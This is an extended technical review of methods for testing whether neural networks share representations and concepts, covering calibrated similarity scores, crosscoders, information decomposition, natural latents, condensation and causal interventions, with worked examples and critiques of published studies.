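Raw similarity scores can rise with model size, regardless of what the models have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. First, wider networks have more chance correlations. For example, two unrelated representations, each with 1,024 independent neurons of equal variance, would have a linear CKA of about 0.5 on a sample of 1,024 pictures. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

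Their correction is to shuffle the captions among the pictures and repeat the whole search many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the original score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

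Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is a coarse standard. When they searched 15 million items, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. In a large collection, a vision model might match a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with another that names the same make. Agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable, so the models share broad categories.

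Their results also show the weakness of CKA in real networks. On a standard set of labelled photographs, CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between vision models. When they instead compared how two models rank all the distances between pictures, the figure was only 51–58%. Three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Models of the same kind largely agree on the finer structure, so it is not noise.

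In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons confused whether a measure is local or global with whether it uses exact distances. They joined all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with model capacity, but the trend flattened when they gave full credit only to links of matching length.

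The global measure still depends largely on local structure. It uses a minimum spanning tree, which always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links join nearest neighbours. The measure also compares distances very strictly. At the middle of its three settings, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's credit to less than 0.0001, so models could agree fairly well on distances and still score close to zero.

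### A proof for linear networks

There is one simple setting in which convergence is provably perfect. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem first published in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). It concerns deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The two networks can have different widths and depths. They receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs and learn to predict the same noisy labels. The proof works roughly as follows:

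1. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs. We can multiply one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, which changes the activations between them but not the final answer. Most of the best solutions therefore don't match across networks.
2. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates the weights using small random samples of the data. It behaves approximately as if it also penalised large gradients.
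3. Among the solutions with equal accuracy, this penalty selects those whose activations depend on the underlying inputs and labels, but not on how each network's inputs were transformed.
4. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale, which means a CKA of 1.

The theorem explains little about how networks come to share concepts, because it assumes that both networks receive exactly the same information and learn the same task. A picture and its caption, for example, don't contain the same information. Ziyin and Chuang note that the match fails if each network's data has features of its own, or if training uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It also fails if we apply different invertible transformations to the two networks' labels, although this leaves the information in the labels unchanged. They say the CKA measured between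 real models is only about 0.2.

### Convergence on the world or on human data?

Another objection is that models may converge because they learn from similar human records. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they design the cameras. Models trained on these records could agree even if there are other sensible ways to divide the world into categories. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should lead to broad agreement on categories. Ziyin and Chuang cite a study that found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data.

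The objection seriously weakens the claim that any intelligent system would develop the same concepts. It matters less for transferring findings between today's models, because a concept that two models learned from the same photographs is still shared. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating concepts assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same variables, so similar training data makes the theorem more likely to apply.

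### Matching individual features

A crosscoder looks for particular features that two models share. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A crosscoder uses the same feature strengths, fj, for both models, but gives each feature a separate direction, dj, in each model:

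activations of model A ≈ Σ fj dj(A)

activations of model B ≈ Σ fj dj(B)

Researchers usually classify a feature as shared if its direction has a similar length in both models, and as exclusive to one model if the length is close to zero in the other.

A shared feature in this sense need not be redundant. For example, the version in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages signals from the two models before selecting the active features. If both models detect dogs but make independent mistakes, the average can be more reliable than either signal, so neither model alone may be enough to determine the feature. A stricter test would calculate the feature from each model separately and check that the two values match.

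Crosscoders can also misclassify shared features as exclusive. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace two such errors to the original training method, which penalises the strength of each feature multiplied by the total length of its two directions. The penalty can shrink a direction to zero in a model that still has the feature weakly. It is also the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive copies of it, so the crosscoder can split a shared concept into two exclusive features.

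Minder and colleagues compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original method classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed a direct test of whether the earlier version lacked them. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length, largely fixed this problem. Even so, over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as its features did.

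Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared two models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, which help to reconstruct both models at once. On artificial data with known concepts, this method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) instead designates some features in advance as shared. With either design, the number of shared or exclusive features depends partly on the researcher's choices, so it is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

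An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other. In Qwen, an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in all five training runs. In Llama, one for American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five. Llama may still have the concept of alignment with the Party but represent it in a different form.

Their best evidence for sharing is an intervention. They took a direction that makes Llama more sycophantic, used the crosscoder's shared features to translate it into a direction in Qwen, and added that to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. This is closer to the evidence we would want than a similarity score, because it identifies a particular trait and tests its effect in both models. However, the two directions could have similar effects when researchers add them but be active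 on different inputs in normal use.

### What remains after unlearning

Another approach is to use PID with the two models as the sources and a chosen label as the target. Goel and colleagues do this to audit unlearning, using a label that marks whether the model was meant to forget a text. They treat the information that the original and altered models share as knowledge that remains, and the information unique to the original model as knowledge that unlearning removed.

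One of their tests used 200 profiles of fictitious authors, and the models had to forget some of these profiles. They tried five unlearning methods on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and estimated redundancy with RINE and linear probes. The table gives their results for Llama, in bits. The last column is the sum of the two estimates.

| Unlearning method | Removed | Remaining | Sum |
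|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the texts | – | 0.002 | – |

Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted texts, left the most information, and RMU left the least. The last row is a control, a model never trained on the texts. It should have no information about which texts the other model was made to forget, and the estimate is close to zero.

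By the PID equations, the removed and remaining information must add up to the information in the original model. The original model is the same in every row, but the sums differ by up to 0.26 bits, so some of the differences between methods must come from the estimation. Gradient ascent and RMU differ by 0.33 bits in remaining information, so RMU may well be better, but the smaller gaps are less convincing.

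The estimates seem useful in practice. Goel and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten material with two attacks, which succeeded more often when more redundancy remained. Redundancy's correlation with attack success ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the models and attacks, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

However, a text's membership of the forget set is different from its content. An unlearning method could scramble a model's activations on exactly the texts it should forget. A probe could then easily distinguish those texts, and the audit would indicate a lot of remaining knowledge even if nobody could recover any facts about the authors. The audit could also miss remaining knowledge, because a model could retain the facts in a form that a linear probe on the last layer can't detect.

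### Auditory networks and the brain

Ferreyra, Plegat and colleagues (2025) applied PID to brains and networks together in *Disentangling redundant and synergistic interactions*. They recorded the brain activity of 21 people listening to natural sounds and gave the same sounds to two nearly identical networks. One network predicts categories of sound, and the other predicts word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then calculated how different every pair of sounds was in each network layer and at each moment of brain activity.

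The two sources were brain activity at two moments, and the target was a layer of one network. The study therefore measured the information about a network's representation that brain activity carries at both moments. It didn't decompose the information that the two networks share. On sounds chosen to make the networks disagree, the word-embedding network had more mutual information with brain activity. Redundancy and synergy between moments were also higher when that network was the target.

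The redundancy result doesn't show that the two moments reflect the same property of the sound. The study used minimum mutual information, which defines redundancy as the smaller of the two moments' information about the network. Redundancy therefore rises whenever a network shares more information with the brain at both moments, even if each moment reflects a different property. Ferreyra and colleagues divided redundancy by the total information, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. To measure what the two networks share, a study could instead use the networks as sources and brain activity as the target.

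### The same label without the same variable

Even a perfect estimate of redundancy about a label would not show that two models have the same internal variable. For two dog detectors that are each right 90% of the time, BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy whether their mistakes are independent or identical. The detectors are the same variable, with 1 bit of mutual information, only if their mistakes are identical. If the mistakes are independent, the detectors agree on 82% of pictures and have 0.320 bits of mutual information.

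A label may also be decodable from a model that doesn't use it as a concept, as can happen even in a network with random weights. Linear probes make this less likely but don't rule it out. For example, a probe could combine features for fur, ears and tails that the model never combines. The redundancy would then reflect a concept that the researcher built from features present in both models.

The choice of pictures can hide differences too. Suppose one model detects dogs' snouts and another detects collars. If every dog in the collection has a visible snout and a collar, and no other picture contains either, the two variables are the same random variable on these pictures. They therefore pass every test based on information, including the conditions for a natural latent. A single picture of a dog with a visible snout but no collar would show that the models had learned different things.

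## Can these measures locate a shared concept?

Measuring how much two models share about dogs is easier than discovering that dogs are something they share. A procedure for finding shared concepts would have to meet six demands:

- It returns a variable, with a value for every picture, and not just an amount of information.
- It works without a target chosen in advance.
- It shows which parts of the networks to compare.
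- It tolerates noise, since two networks rarely make exactly the same mistakes.
- We can estimate it from a realistic number of inputs when the representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.
- It finds something that the networks use.

None of the measures covered so far meets all six:

| Measure | Returns a variable | Needs no target | Chooses the parts | Tolerates noise | Practical for large layers | Shows use |
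|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information, BROJA, shared exclusions | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Blackwell redundancy | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gács–Körner common information | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Wyner common information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| O-information | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| CKA and neighbour agreement | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
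| Crosscoders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural latents | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Condensation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Most PID measures don't meet the first two demands, because they need a target and return only an amount of information. Blackwell redundancy returns a variable but needs a target. The O-information and the similarity scores need no target, but they reduce a whole system to one number.

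The remaining measures return variables without needing a target, and they differ mainly in how noise and network size affect them. The Gács–Körner variable carries no information once noise makes every combination of values possible. Natural latents and condensation allow small errors, but they are of little use when errors reach 10%. "Partly" in the fifth column means that a method works for Gaussian variables, for small groups of neurons, or through a trained approximation. Only the similarity scores and crosscoders are regularly used on large models.

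Condensation comes closest to identifying which parts share a concept, because it assigns each latent to a set of variables. But the researcher still decides whether those variables are neurons, layers or words.

The last column contains only "no" because all these methods use only recorded activations. Suppose one neuron fires exactly when there is a dog, but every weight leading out of it is zero. Its recorded activations look the same as those of a neuron that determines the network's answer, so no calculation on the recordings can distinguish the two.

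### A bit planted in two networks

We can see how the measures behave by planting a concept ourselves. Let C be a fair bit, such as whether the picture shows a dog. Networks A and B each have a layer of two neurons. In A, one neuron equals C and the other is a private fair bit that has nothing to do with B. B stores C in one of three ways:

- Copy: one neuron equals C, and the other is a private fair bit, R.
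- Parity: one neuron equals R, and the other equals the XOR of C and R.
- Noisy copy: one neuron equals C but is flipped 10% of the time, and the other equals R.

The table gives the results in bits, except for CKA. For single neurons, it shows the best match between any neuron in A and any neuron in B.

| Measure | Parts compared | Copy | Parity | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Single neurons | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
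| Mutual information | Whole layers | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| BROJA redundancy about C | Single neurons | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| BROJA redundancy about C | Whole layers | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Gács–Körner common information | Whole layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wyner common information | Whole layers | 1 | 1 | 0.873 |
| Total error of C as a natural latent | Whole layers | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Linear CKA | Whole layers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |

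In the parity case, neither of B's neurons alone has any information about C, so comparing single neurons can't find C. The shared-exclusions measure would give 0.415 bits, but it would give the same value for any unrelated fair bit. Comparing whole layers succeeds because B's two neurons together determine C, and the Gács–Körner variable is then C itself. Linear CKA fails even on whole layers because it uses only covariances, and a linear probe on B would fail too.

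When B's copy of C is noisy, the Gács–Körner variable is a constant. Wyner's latent still exists, but it matches C on only about 95% of pictures because it lies halfway between A's accurate copy and B's noisy one. C is barely acceptable as a natural latent, since even a constant has a total error of only 0.531 bits.

Using whole layers works only when C is the only thing they share. Suppose both networks also encode whether the picture is bright, as an independent fair bit L. The largest variable that each layer determines on its own then has four values, one for each combination of C and L. The probabilities don't distinguish C from the XOR of C and L, which is also a fair bit that each layer determines. A third network that encodes C but not L would help, because a perfect condensation would assign C to all three networks and the rest of what A and B share to those two only.

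### Searching for triples

A search for a natural latent doesn't have to start by constructing one. It can instead look for the triples that Wentworth and Lorell suggested in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which each variable explains the dependence between the other two. Applied to two networks, the search would go as follows:

1. Record many variables from both networks, such as neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and sort each into a few levels.
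2. For every triple, estimate I(X;Y|Z), I(X;Z|Y) and I(Y;Z|X).
3. Keep the triples in which all three values are close to zero but every pair of variables is strongly dependent. Without the second condition, any three unrelated neurons would pass.
4. Work out what the three variables all determine, by grouping together values that can occur together.

Each variable in a triple serves as the candidate latent for the other two, so this requires no training. The drawback is the number of triples to check, which is about 1.3 billion for two layers of 1,000 neurons.

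Noise is a more serious problem. Three dog detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes share 0.320 bits per pair, and each pair still shares 0.091 bits once we know the third. A strict threshold would therefore reject this triple, and a loose one would admit triples that don't share a single concept. The search also misses concepts encoded as parity. A's copy of C and B's two neurons form an XOR triple, so any two are completely dependent given the third.

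The computer-checked theorem in Lorell's *Redux* (2026) is weak here. With four-level variables and 10,000 inputs, sampling bias alone adds about 0.0026 bits to each of the three errors. Even with the constant of 96, the theorem then guarantees only a latent with a total error below about 0.75 bits. An experimenter would do better to compute the shared quantity for each triple and measure its errors directly.

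Wentworth and Lorell called this search relatively easy and named it as one of their next projects in August 2025, but they don't seem to have published any results.

### Maximising information at a fixed entropy

Daniel C, in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, replaces the two conditions for a natural latent with one quantity to maximise. For two observed variables, let S be the sum of what each reveals about the latent:

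S = I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)

If Λ is a function of the observed pair, then

mediation error = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − S

sum of redundancy errors = 2H(Λ) − S

Once we fix the entropy of Λ, the only thing left to vary is S, and raising it lowers both errors equally. In the first version of the planted example, where B has an exact copy of C, some possible latents are:

| Latent | Entropy | S | Mediation error | Redundancy errors |
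|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's private bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C and A's private bit | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The procedure is to choose an entropy, find the latent with the highest S, and repeat for other entropies until both errors are small. Here both are small at 1 bit. With the noisy copy, no entropy makes both small. A latent with too little entropy leaves dependence unexplained, and one with too much is hard to recover from a single network.

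Daniel C expects this to take less computation than optimising the two conditions directly, which seems right. We only need to estimate how much information each network carries about Λ, and this can't exceed the entropy of Λ. So if Λ has only a few bits of entropy, the limits on estimating large amounts of information hardly matter. But we still have to search through the possible functions of thousands of activations, and for discrete variables there may be no function with exactly the chosen entropy.

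The method has a worse problem with ordinary networks. If each of two layers determines the picture, any one-bit function of the picture reaches the maximum S of 2 bits, whether it marks dogs or an arbitrary half of the collection. Limiting the decoder helps, but a linear decoder would miss the parity version of C, and a decoder powerful enough to find it would also find many variables that neither network uses.

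With many networks, the sum can also hide a failure. If nine of ten networks encode C and the tenth doesn't, the average redundancy error is only 0.1 bits. Experimenters should therefore report each network's error separately.

### Listing where each latent occurs

A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggests using the lattice from PID to organise latents. In PID, a label such as {1}{23} refers to an amount of information. Here it would refer to a variable that we can recover from source 1 alone, or from sources 2 and 3 together. Given a latent, we would do the following:

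1. Test whether each single neuron determines it, to within some tolerance.
2. Test pairs, then larger groups, skipping any group that contains one that has already passed.
3. Label the latent with the groups that passed.

In the planted example, C would have the label {a}{b1} when B has an exact copy of it, and {a}{b1b2} when B stores it as a parity. The label shows which parts to compare, whereas with the other methods the researcher has to choose them. This approach also avoids the contradictions in PID, because the amounts for different labels don't have to add up to a total.

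The comment describes using the labels to identify which latents are common to all agents that see different but overlapping data. It also suggests adding each latent to the list of variables, so that higher-level concepts could be functions of lower-level ones.

The method requires a latent, so it can only be used after one of the other searches has found one. For 100 neurons, testing every single neuron and pair takes 5,050 tests, but codes spread over many neurons involve too many groups to test. If any 20 of the 100 neurons determined C, but no 19 did, C's label would list about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. The tests must also use new pictures, or large groups will seem to determine any latent.

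### Training two encoders to agree

The most practical option may be to train a small network, called an encoder, on each model's activations. This builds on Kleinman and colleagues' methods for common and redundant information, and would have these steps:

1. Show both models the same pictures and record one layer from each.
2. Train one encoder on each layer, so that the two give the same output for every picture. Also reward them for varied outputs, or both will settle on a constant.
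3. On new pictures, measure how much uncertainty each layer leaves about the other encoder's output. This is the redundancy error.
4. Train one model to predict B's layer from the shared output alone, and another to predict it from the shared output and A's layer. The difference between their errors estimates the mediation error.

The procedure takes about as much compute as training a few probes, except for step 4, which involves predicting a whole layer. For the noisy copy, as with RINE, the result depends on how strongly training penalises disagreement. For the parity example, the encoders must be able to compute an XOR.

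Step 4 will usually fail for any single concept, because two layers that respond to the same picture share much more information than whether it shows a dog. If they also share brightness, C leaves that part of their dependence unexplained. One remedy is to show the models different photographs of the same dog, so that lighting and camera noise no longer match. But someone has to decide which photographs belong together, and that decision partly determines which concepts the procedure can find.

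### Random weights and shuffled pictures

All four procedures need controls, because a search through enough variables will always find some matches by chance. One control is to shuffle the pictures for one network and repeat the whole search, as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration. Any matches still found between the networks are spurious.

Another control is to replace one or both models with copies with random weights. These copies also preserve the picture, so they can reveal variables that the networks share only because both preserve it, which shuffling can't detect. If the encoders agree on a variable just as well when B is random, the agreement isn't evidence that B learned a concept. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can get similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. This control is most informative when the decoder is simple.

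To test whether the procedure misses shared information, we can add a known bit to the recorded activations of both networks, as a copy, a parity or a noisy copy, and see whether the procedure recovers it. If it doesn't, its failure to find a natural concept is weak evidence that the networks don't share that concept.

### Information that a network uses

A variable can pass all these controls and still play no part in what the network does. For example, in the language model studied in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a single linear probe could decode a variable under all four task conditions. But when the researchers replaced the outputs of individual components with averages, only one component was selectively necessary for the tasks that required the variable.

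Researchers usually test whether a network uses a piece of information with an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) relates to the statistical study of causes and effects. We run the network on a picture of a dog but replace some of its activations with those it produces for a picture of a cat. If the answer changes to "cat", the replaced part carries the effect of the picture on the answer. Researchers call such a part a mediator, which is a causal claim about one network. In the theory of natural latents, a mediator only explains a statistical dependence.

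Interventions can also find what correlations between single neurons miss. Suppose B uses its parity neurons to decide whether there is a dog. If we hold either neuron at 0, B's answers become random, although neither neuron alone has any information about dogs. To change the answer reliably from "dog" to "cat", we have to replace both neurons together.

Controlling a network by changing a variable doesn't prove that the network normally uses that variable. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a compact variable predicts the model's behaviour, whether changing it controls the behaviour, and whether the unmodified model relies on it. Changing the activations along a direction can control the behaviour even when the unmodified model doesn't rely on that direction, because later layers may respond to an artificial signal that they rarely receive.

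The protocol in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is a good model for the third test. The variable must predict the result before the model reaches the decisive point. Removing it must do more harm than similar sham interventions, and inserting the correct value into a failed attempt must make it succeed more often than random changes do. The effect must also clearly exceed that of the strongest sham. A single random control might do unusually well or badly by luck, so *Gathered, Not Admitted* compares removing a concept's direction with removing the directions of other concepts, one at a time.

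To locate a concept shared between two networks, A and B, we would need to run these tests in both, using the same latent. Reading the latent's value from A and setting it in B would be better evidence, and is close to what Jiralerspong and Bricken did with sycophancy.

Intervening on every candidate would take a lot of compute, so a filter that needs less would help. *In Search of Natural Features* develops Stefan Heimersheim and Francisco Ferreira's idea that a network is likely to correct errors in the features that are important to its computation. If later layers remove small disturbances to a dog feature but not to an arbitrary direction, the dog feature is the better candidate. This would also partly answer Adragna's question of which of the huge number of natural latents in a dataset an advanced AI would learn.

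### Attempts on trained networks

The few attempts to compute natural latents in trained networks have produced little. Wentworth reported in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed. A calculation of "local" abstractions in an image generator worked quite well, but Wentworth later explained that the generator was a small network for handwritten digits and that the standard for success was low, since any natural-looking movement in the image counted.

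In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside a larger image generator, for example to move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and because they had taken the quickest option at every step, the failure taught them little about the theory. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025), how networks represent the structure of the world is a wide-open problem. Natural latents show which information has to pass between parts of the world, but they reveal much less about the form that information takes inside a network.

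Condensation has had a more informative test. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner calculated its score for features of language models, apparently for the first time. The observed variables were the words in a short piece of text, and the candidate latents came from the model's activations at the last word. The steps were:

1. Run 50,000 pieces of text through the model.
2. Extract features with a sparse autoencoder, with principal component analysis (PCA), or with random projections as a control.
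3. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no variable by choosing a threshold.
4. Assign it to the words with which it has mutual information.
5. Calculate how many bits the features save compared with storing every word separately.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. Its score was best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the true rate. In both a small transformer and GPT-2 small, the autoencoder beat PCA on the openings of children's stories, and PCA beat random projections. The best feature marked the phrase "once upon a time there was a". In three settings with nothing to find, including random passages from the web, every method's saving was within about 0.1 bits of zero.

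PCA beat the autoencoder on a task in which GPT-2 had to detect that the first word of a list had been repeated. The shared concept was the identity of that word, which takes 5.6 bits to specify because there were 50 possible words. Each autoencoder feature detected one word, so it was active about 2% of the time, and four such features can carry at most 0.57 bits. Each PCA feature was active for about 20% of the words, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends on whether the features have the same form as the concept, and a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

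The experiment also shows that measuring correlation rather than use can change which words a concept is assigned to. Kirchner trained a small transformer on the earlier example of three words that share a topic. Mutual information describes the text, and it correctly assigned the topic to all three words. Deleting the topic from the activations and checking which predictions get worse would show how the model uses the topic. This method would assign the topic only to words 2 and 3, because the model has to predict word 1 before it has seen anything that reveals the topic.

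These results show that the condensation score can rank methods of extracting features in small systems, but they don't test Eisenstat's claim that two good condensations must contain matching concepts. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same information to the same words. Repeating this with two separately trained language models would test whether the models share those concepts.
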